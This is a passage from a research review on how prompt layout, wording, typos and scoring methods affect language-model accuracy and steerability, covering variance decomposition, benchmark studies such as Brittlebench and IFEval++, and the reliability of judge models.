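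Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat the variance they attribute to prompt version as an upper bound. Their appendix splits the total variance into item difficulty, prompt version and run-to-run chance. To estimate the chance part, researchers have to run each prompt several times and measure how much the results vary between runs. The average of R runs still contains 1/R of that variance, so researchers have to subtract this amount before attributing the remaining differences to the prompt version. If a model answered by tossing a coin, almost no variance would remain after the subtraction.

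Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model always chooses the likelier answer to a true-or-false question, which rounds its chance of being right to 0 or 1. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the rounding removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It also distorts tests of format. A layout that lowers the chance of the right answer from 51% to 49% appears to reverse the answer, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% appears to have no effect. For single-token answers, Miller recommends using the probability of the right answer as the score, which avoids both problems.

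The effect of chance depends on the quantity measured. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, and chance explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and chance 34%, so a single run would be weak evidence of a prompt's effect on that number. Five of the ten prompts used strategies meant to change the output, such as a creative persona or a worked example, so the 36% is not a measure of brittleness.

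Some studies seem to contradict each other because they analyze different variances. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues found that it accounted for over half on the same test. But Messing analyzed the variance of the average score, where flips on individual questions mostly cancel out, while Romanou and colleagues analyzed the variance of single answers. Model B would look perfectly stable in Messing's analysis and completely unstable in theirs. The two studies also used different models and prompt versions, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

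Error bars need care as well. The usual standard error assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for questions in the same group, or cluster:

```
clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum over i ≠ j in the same cluster

of (score_i − mean)(score_j − mean)
```

Here n is the number of questions, and each pair counts once in each order. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one. Prompt versions create clusters in the same way. A hundred questions in ten versions give 1,000 answers, but these aren't independent, because a hard question tends to be hard in every version. One solution is to average each question's scores over its versions, then calculate the standard error across questions.

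Researchers should compare two versions of a prompt by taking the difference in score on each question, because this pairing removes the effect of question difficulty, which both versions share. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Wang compared models rather than prompts, but the same arithmetic applies.

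Repeated runs of the same prompt are less useful for estimating a model's average score. On MMLU, Messing found that running one prompt three times per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the same budget for new questions first and then for new prompt versions. A study of reliability still needs some repeats, because without them researchers cannot distinguish a prompt effect from chance.

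### Combining reliability with steering error

These measures could all be applied to steering error. Chang and colleagues' general formula for evaluating a model already averages over the different prompts that could express one goal. But their main test uses a single template, and the other prompts they tried were meant to improve the result, not to be equivalent versions of one request.

No published study appears to measure steering error over several equivalent prompt versions and report how much it varies. Two works come fairly close. Sclar and colleagues note that spread could be calculated for text length, formality or toxicity, but they calculate it for accuracy. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) tests whether activation steering still works when the instruction is reworded. It finds that the overall benefit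 persists in a small Llama model, but it measures performance on reasoning problems, not distance from a requested text.

The simplest way to fill the gap would be to calculate the steering error for each version, averaged over several runs, and report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst version. But the output could still change a lot without changing these figures. The user in the earlier example wanted a text at 0.7 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. One version of the prompt might produce a text at (0.6, 0.7) and another a text at (0.6, 0.1). Both have a steering error of about 0.32, even though one text is far too formal and the other far too casual.

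Squaring the error and splitting it reveals the problem:

```
average squared steering error
  = squared distance from the request to the average output
  + variance of the output between versions
  + variance of the output between runs of the same version
```

In the example, with no variation between runs, the average output is (0.6, 0.4). Its squared distance from the request is 0.01, and the variance between versions is 0.09, so nine-tenths of the squared error comes from the choice of version. A developer could reduce that part by finding a better version or making the model less sensitive. The other tenth would remain even if every version gave the average output.

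A full test with five versions of each of the 2,048 requests in Chang and colleagues' test, and five runs of each version, would require 51,200 rewrites. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a smaller design for survey questions, with ten runs of one standard prompt to measure chance variation and one run of each of 30 variants to measure sensitivity to wording. The variants ran at temperature 0, so the two standard deviations come from different conditions and are not strictly comparable.

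When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, that design also treats the variation as undefined, not zero, so that constant refusal is not counted as stability. Tests of steering error would need a similar rule. Chang and colleagues discard refusals and unusable rewrites before scoring. This makes little difference with their single template, because they rejected at most six responses in any test. In a test with many versions of a prompt, however, a version that led the model to refuse the hardest requests could have the lowest steering error, because those requests would not be scored.

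## How much the layout and wording of a prompt change the output

Most studies that vary the prompt measure accuracy. Only a few check whether the model followed an instruction, which is a closer measure of steerability. In both kinds of study, the size of the effect depends on the model and on whether only the layout changes or the wording does too.

### Changes to the layout alone

Sclar and colleagues generated the formats for FormatSpread from a small grammar. A basic field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can vary the casing of the label, the separator, the space between fields and the numbering of a list, for example "(A)" or "[I]". The wording of the labels stays the same, so the formats for a task differ only in layout.

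Sclar and colleagues applied the grammar to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five examples in the prompt. Across ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

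Some of the largest differences came from changing a single character. In a task that asks the model to sort passages into four types of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so with the colons the model was systematically favouring wrong answers. Casing had smaller effects. Changing capitals to lower case raised accuracy by 10 points on one task, while changing to capitals raised it by 7 points on another.

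Good prompt formats are hard to find by trial and error. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the chain. It did in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would produce. A developer who keeps every small change that helps may therefore never reach the best format.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on prompts with the same instructions, examples and question, written as plain text, markdown, JSON or YAML. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with markdown. The newer GPT-4 version did better with markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON.

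He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more robust than GPT-3.5. The median spread over seven tests supports this, at about 11 points for both GPT-3.5 versions and 7 points for both GPT-4 versions. But a GPT-4 version had the largest spread in the study, solving 76.2% of the HumanEval programming problems with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. Scoring may explain part of this drop, as Hua and colleagues argue it does for prompt sensitivity more generally.

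In the same study, GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to the markdown and JSON prompts on MMLU only 16% of the time, even at temperature 0. This figure probably counts differences in the text of the response as well as in the option chosen, because even two unrelated sets of answers to four-option questions, one 60% correct and the other 50% correct, would pick the same option about 37% of the time.

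Among later models, the strongest seem less affected by layout. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) asked 11 models to write database queries. The models used search tools to look up the database's structure in files written in YAML, markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed for language models. The spread across formats was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 9.8 to 20.1 for the five open models. Among cheaper commercial models, it was 1.6 points for GPT-5 mini but 12.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. McMillan's summary gives a range of 1.6 to 5.4 for "frontier models", which leaves out the Haiku result.

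Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across the four formats, and the difference was not statistically significant. Format still affected individual models, but these effects partly cancelled out in the average. Llama 4 Maverick scored 71% with markdown and 51% with JSON, while Kimi K2 scored 82% with YAML and 71% with markdown. Kutomanov recounts that Eliav, who varied both the format and the length of a list of rules, also found no universally best format.

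McMillan's totals imply roughly 100 queries for each model and format, each run once, so gaps of a few points could be chance. The experiment changed the layout of the reference material but not of the request. Layout affected how the models worked as well as their accuracy. TOON files are about 25% smaller than YAML, yet the models used 38% more tokens with them on average. Some models searched for patterns from more familiar notations before finding the right one. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON for a query that took three with YAML.

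### Typos, padding and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA, along with a programming test and a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how many points of accuracy four of the models lost on the multiple-choice tests.

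| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase, an added explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
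| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Average of the four | | 2.6 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 |

Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of its kind, averaged over the six tests. The bottom row is an average of four worst cases, so a typical change would cause a smaller loss.

Romanou and colleagues checked whether the changes preserved meaning by having a judge model examine 100 samples for each combination of test and change. Three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words. A change preserved meaning if the right answer stayed the same and the prompt kept everything needed to find it. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the prompt kept all the crucial information.

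A prompt can meet this criterion and still be harder to read. Much of the headline result comes from typos, which don't change the layout. Word-level changes make up 63% of the total used to calculate Claude Opus 4.5's average and 45% of the total for GPT-5. Padding, the closest of the four to pure layout, lowered both commercial models' scores by less than 2 points. It did much more damage to some open models, especially small ones. Paraphrasing was nearly harmless for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

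The other findings also depend on which models and prompt changes they cover. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two models next to each other in the ranking swapped places. Quotation marks and line breaks altered the ranking most. Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, though both shares are upper bounds.

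Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but did little to protect it from typos, deleted words and extra spaces. The average loss from these changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The effects of such flaws can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

### Following the same instruction in different words

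*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still follow an instruction when the prompt changes slightly. Its test set, IFEval++, extends IFEval with nine close variants of each of the 541 original prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a compatible but distracting constraint, and three change the request slightly, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. GPT-5-mini was given the scoring code and checked the variants for errors.

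The main score counts a task only if the model succeeds on all ten of its prompts. It works like an all-versions score, except that some of the prompts ask for something slightly different. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed for three of the 46 models.

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | Original and three with a distractor | Original and three with a changed request | All ten |
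|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative fall of any model, 18.3%, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, 61.8%. Rewording explains only part of these falls. GPT-5 dropped by 5.5 points with rewording alone, compared with 17.5 points over all ten prompts. Part of any fall also comes from having more chances to fail, since a model that passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed all ten more often than that because its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

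The ranking of models also changed when they had to pass all ten versions of a prompt. Gemma-3-27B rose from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to seventh. Training mattered even between models of the same size. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten versions on 71.0% of tasks, compared with 57.1% for its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B. Dong and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning in four models. More reasoning usually helped, particularly for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

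In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and changed only the number, in steps of ten from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail on many of the prompts. The two requests differ, but a user would expect a model that can meet one limit to meet the other.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the request the same and changed only its wording. They gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 short questions to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every version three times. The table covers the 11 models in the main analysis, which excludes two Gemini models.

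| Wording of the instruction | Answers with the exact count | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
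| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably not due to chance. When Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction again in a second experiment, compliance was 49.2%, almost the same as the first time. The last column shows a simple form of steering error, which the worst wording roughly quadrupled. These results partly fill the gap in the literature on steering error across prompt versions, but only for one attribute.

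Few people would write "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", so a second comparison is more relevant to ordinary use. Nine of the models complied with the plain instruction in 54.9% of answers. Compliance fell to 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", a natural sentence with no negation. With a longer positive sentence that did not put the number at the end, compliance was 48.2%. The position of the number therefore seems to matter, and negation is not the whole explanation for lower compliance.

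The best wording also varied by model, which affects comparisons between them. Changing the plain instruction to "Use no word count except N" changed the order of 24.1% of model pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

These effects may be larger than users would see with most instructions. The models met the exact count only about half the time at best, and an answer that is one word off fails, so a small shift in length can change the result. Zhan and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, though reasoning might have helped it count. But the "avoid" wording also had the lowest compliance when the prompt asked for 8 to 12 words or for a keyword to appear exactly once. Wording also affected the results of a test with JSON output, though in a different direction.

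### Whether better prompts are also steadier

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to score answers from 1 to 100, because many requests have no exact test. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and had a model write ten variants of each. Some variants changed the sentence structure or tone, while others added irrelevant background, vague qualifiers such as "roughly", or typos. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals. Xie and colleagues then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each instruction's 11 scores.

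Instructions that scored higher on average also scored more consistently. The standard deviation accounted for about 70% of the variance in the mean, and the researchers call the relationship a scaling law. But much of this relationship could be arithmetic. Scores cannot exceed 100, so a group with a very high mean has little room to vary. One low score among high ones also lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If ten answers score 90 and an eleventh scores 40, the mean falls from 90 to 85.5 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 14.4.

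The scoring adds to the variation because the judge compared all 11 answers at once and was instructed to give different scores even for subtle differences. Each prompt also had only one answer, so the standard deviation includes chance variation. With one answering model and one judge, the correlation is weak evidence that good prompts are steady because of their quality.

Xie and colleagues also found that instructions with high and steady scores more often contained technical terms, such as "algorithm", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They then had a model add such terms and directions to 2,000 prompts in each of six areas. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell in all six areas, by 23% to 53%. For code, it fell from 13.0 to 7.7 while the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2. But the mean fell from 78.9 to 72.6 in creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5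 in health.

This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the prompts directly, but it also changes the task. In the paper's example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for QuickSort, a specific sorting method. The answers vary less because fewer answers now fit the request. That is useful if the user wanted QuickSort, but otherwise the new prompt makes the answers more consistent by adding a constraint the user didn't ask for. Such constraints may explain the lower scores in creative writing.

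### Why equivalent prompts lead to different outputs

Sclar and colleagues showed that a model's internal activations still contain information about the prompt's format just before it writes its first token. They recorded LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer activations for prompts in ten formats, then trained a simple classifier to identify the format from them. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart using only two summary dimensions of the activations also tended to have a larger spread in performance across formats, with a moderate correlation of 0.42.

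Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how such internal differences affect the output. They treat the model as a function from an internal state *h* to the log probability of the next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line. For two equivalent prompts with states *h₀* and *h₁*, it gives:

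```
change in ln P(next token)    ≈  gradient at h₀ · (h₁ − h₀)
|change in ln P(next token)|  ≤  length of the gradient × distance from h₀ to h₁
```

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes as the state moves. The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds within the approximation. If the two prompts lead to nearly the same state, or the function is nearly flat there, the next token must have almost the same probability after either prompt. The probabilities may differ a lot if the states are far apart and the function is steep.

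Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose. By contrast, in an image classifier they trained, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive because they disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

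The image classifier and language model results are not quite comparable, because Liu and Chu rescaled every internal state to the same length for the classifier but used raw distances for the language models. Raw distances can grow only because the states get larger. A high bound also allows a large change in probability but doesn't imply one, because the states may differ in a direction that barely affects the next token. A straight-line approximation is least reliable when the states are far apart, and the account depends on it most in those cases.

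Two further results make the account more plausible. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell when Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer. Some fall is expected when a difference is removed partway through the calculation, but the result confirms that differences in these states contribute to differences in output.

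The account also fits the pattern in *Brittlebench*. Typos moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, casing and punctuation, while paraphrases that replaced a few words moved it least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, because a misspelt word often breaks into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most of the sequence intact. A typo may therefore disrupt the model's input more than a new word does, even though it is usually a smaller change to a human reader.

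## Whether the sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

A model may score lower under one prompt version than another because it gave more wrong answers, or because it gave the same answers in a form the scoring program did not recognise. Hua and colleagues argue that the second explanation accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity earlier studies reported.

### The argument against the scoring

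Hua and colleagues argue that earlier studies scored answers by likelihood or by rigid matching, and that these methods mark right answers wrong when a model puts them in an unexpected form. The prompt affects how often that happens. They report that most of the variation disappears when a judge model compares the meaning of the answers instead. They also consider high sensitivity surprising because developers train models on instructions phrased in many ways.

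In likelihood scoring, a program computes the probability that the model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question and counts the most probable option as the answer, so the model does not have to write one. In rigid matching, the model writes an answer and a program compares some part of it with the correct one. For questions about stories, Hua and colleagues used a score based on shared words, which gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

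The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the harder GPQA Diamond. The other three had open-ended questions: NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on mathematics and SimpleQA on facts. Every question appeared in 12 templates, with GPT-4o paraphrasing the original prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash then received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched.

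On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models was 0.30 under likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. Under likelihood scoring, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of these four models.

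An older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed the same pattern. When the judge scored its answers, its standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. One would expect this rise in accuracy if the original scoring had missed many right answers.

The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA, the rank correlation among the open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 for GPQA under the judge includes the three commercial models, which are not in the likelihood figure.

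The results on MATH suggest that a judge model is not always necessary. The scoring program for MATH simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether this program or the judge scored the answers. The problem is therefore crude matching, which a careful program can avoid.

### When likelihood scoring is steady

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared likelihood scoring with written answers by giving eight small models 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks in several formats. In one condition, a program ranked the answer options by probability. In the other, the model wrote its answer, and a program tidied the text and looked for an exact match. Written answers were less stable for all eight models, which is the opposite of what the argument would suggest. The table shows four of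 the models.

| Model | Accuracy, written answers | Standard deviation | Accuracy, ranked options | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.055 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 | 0.055 | 0.46 | 0.045 |

Gemma-2-9B had a standard deviation of 0.28 under likelihood scoring in one study and 0.015 in the other. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this gap, though neither study tested this. Seleznyov and colleagues changed only separators, casing, spacing and option labels, and they included two solved examples in the same format, which showed the model how an answer should begin. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues had no examples, and five of the 12 specified a form of answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this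 instruction will start with "I", so the probability of "A" or "B" at that point may be a poor measure of its choice.

The comparison therefore weakens the argument that likelihood scoring causes the sensitivity, since this method can give very consistent results when the prompt makes the form of the answer clear. It does not rule out exact matching as a cause. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was 11 points lower when it had to write its answers and they had to match exactly, which suggests that some were right but in the wrong form. A judge model could have separated these from real mistakes, but Seleznyov and colleagues did not use one.

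### Answers that still flip under human scoring

Hua and colleagues also had three people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The markers agreed closely with the judge overall. They gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, which the paper presents as evidence that templates have minimal impact. For the other 27%, however, the verdict switched between right and wrong at least once.

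Requiring 12 identical verdicts is strict, because a single odd answer breaks the agreement. The brittleness share does not have this problem. The paper does not report this share, but it can be calculated from Fleiss' kappa, which the paper does report and which measures agreement between the templates, corrected for chance. With 12 templates, the brittleness share is (1 − kappa) × 11/12.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates | Implied brittleness share |
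|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 19% |

Even when people marked the answers, the prompt version accounted for between a fifth and a third of the variance. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 14% of the sampled questions flipped, but the flips largely cancelled out, and the standard deviation of the model's accuracy was 0.005. The claim that variation nearly vanishes is right about average scores on some benchmarks, but a user who asks one question may still get a different answer when the prompt changes.

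These figures come from small samples, and 14% of 50 questions is only seven. Some flips may also be marking errors, especially on NarrativeQA, where the three markers agreed least. On MATH, the templates also differed in the solved examples they included, so some flips there may come from a change in content.

### Errors that judge models make

Replacing a crude scoring program with a judge model removes one source of error but can introduce others, such as leniency. If two prompt versions produce 20% and 60% acceptable answers, and a judge wrongly passes half of the unacceptable ones, the scores become 60% and 80%. The spread halves from 40 to 20 percentage points, although the tested model's behaviour is the same.

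Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found leniency of this kind in the IFEval experiment that Kutomanov cites. They used both a program and GPT-4o to measure the perfect-response rate, the share of responses that satisfy every instruction in the prompt. With ten compatible instructions, the rate was 0.213 when scored by the program and 0.657 when scored by GPT-4o. With five, it was 0.574 and 0.815. At least 44 of every 100 responses to the ten-instruction prompts must therefore have broken an instruction and still passed GPT-4o's check. GPT-4o's scores also understated the decline between five and ten instructions by more than half, showing a fall of 16 points where the program's showed 36.

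This shows that steady scores from a judge are not enough to establish that a model is steady. The judge in the study by Hua and colleagues may have been less lenient, since its task of comparing an answer with a reference is easier than checking ten rules, and people confirmed most of its verdicts.

Judge models are also sensitive to their own prompts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". The study also ran every prompt twice, to subtract the disagreement that occurs even when the wording stays the same. It excluded results where a judge gave the same verdict on a repeated prompt less than 90% of the time, because rewording can do little to reduce agreement that is already low.

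Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage, and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. More than half of the drop for coherence came from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small disagreements; when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the drop was 7.4 points. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and after allowing for this, only the effects on factual accuracy and coherence clearly exceeded the 2 points that the researchers had set as practically meaningful. The researchers published all the paired instructions, but no independent rater checked that they were equivalent.

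*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often model judges contradict themselves. Two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of responses 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. In a smaller test with ten questions, switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. For these pairs, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

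These findings seem to count only weakly against Hua and colleagues. Their judging prompt stayed the same across the 12 templates, so its wording could not have made one template look better than another. An erratic judge would also normally add variation to the scores rather than remove it. Their own results show a small sign of this. The scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.020 when Gemini judged them and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini did.

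The findings in *JudgeSense* matter more for measuring steerability, because its judges had no reference answer, just as a judge has none when deciding whether a summary is formal enough. Researchers who use a judge for such qualities need to vary the judge's prompt as well as the model's to tell whether a result depends on how they prompted the judge.

### How *Brittlebench* reads answers

*Brittlebench* helps test how far the objection applies, because it found large effects without using likelihood scoring or a judge to grade the answers. For the multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues told the models to reason as they liked but to put the letter of their final answer inside a pair of tags. A program read only the text between the tags, so a model lost no marks for how it phrased its reasoning, but a right answer outside the tags counted as wrong.

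Missing or unreadable tags probably lowered the weaker models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below chance, when the prompt included examples and was surrounded by quotation marks. A model that understood the task badly but always gave a letter should score close to chance, so missing or unreadable tags are a more likely explanation for much of the drop than a sudden loss of knowledge. The paper does not report how many there were.

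Some of the sensitivity of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model, clearly lies in its choice of answer rather than in lost tags. In their analysis of its step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which the program could not extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main results. The difference does not measure how many answers the program missed, because the model's accuracy on unaltered prompts also differed between the two analyses (92% and 79%).

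### A wrong answer or a wrong form

Whether a scoring program is too strict depends on what the user wants. One template used by Hua and colleagues asks for an answer in the form "The answer is [choice]." Suppose the right option is B and the model replies only "B". If the aim is to test whether the model knows the answer, rejecting this reply is a scoring error. If a developer's software searches for the full sentence, the reply is a failure of control because the model didn't follow the requested format.

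The judge would mark the reply as correct in both cases, because its instructions were to consider only the selected answer. Its steady scores are therefore evidence that the models' average accuracy is robust, but not that the models are steerable, because the scores would be the same whether the models followed the requested forms reliably or hardly at all.

The missing tags in *Brittlebench* are also a failure to steer the model, since the prompt explicitly required them. It would help to report the share of responses with readable tags separately from the accuracy of the answers inside them. But the accuracy figure would be too high for a model that omits the tags mainly on hard questions.

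The objection is much weaker against studies that check the requested form itself. Zhan and colleagues measured what the prompt had asked for by counting the words in each answer. Most of the checks in IFEval++ also measure what the prompt asks for.

Sometimes the form of an output matters even though the prompt does not mention it. In the programming test in *Brittlebench*, models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which broke variable names. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9% under word-level changes. A judge might recognise the intended logic and pass the code, even though it would not run.

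Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which adding a request about the form of the answer lowered one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A single accuracy score cannot show whether the model failed to solve the problems or solved them but wrote the answers in a way the scoring program could not read. Scoring content and form separately would distinguish the two.

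## What the length of the input does on its own

Attaching a long report to a one-line request can change three things at once. The model has to read far more tokens, some of the new text may compete with the request or the passage that matters, and if the request comes first, the whole report separates it from the answer. Any of these could make the output worse, so a test of length has to keep the amount of competing text and the distance between the request and the answer fixed.

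Early tests did not do this. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) recounts the two best-known results. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions about sets of documents and found that accuracy was highest when the relevant information was at the start or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested 18 models and found that performance fell as inputs grew, even when the relevant information was easy to find, an effect they called "context rot".

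### Padding a problem with text that does not matter

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by lengthening problems that models can solve in short form. They split each problem into the evidence, which held all the necessary facts, and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and an invented task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds three of them.

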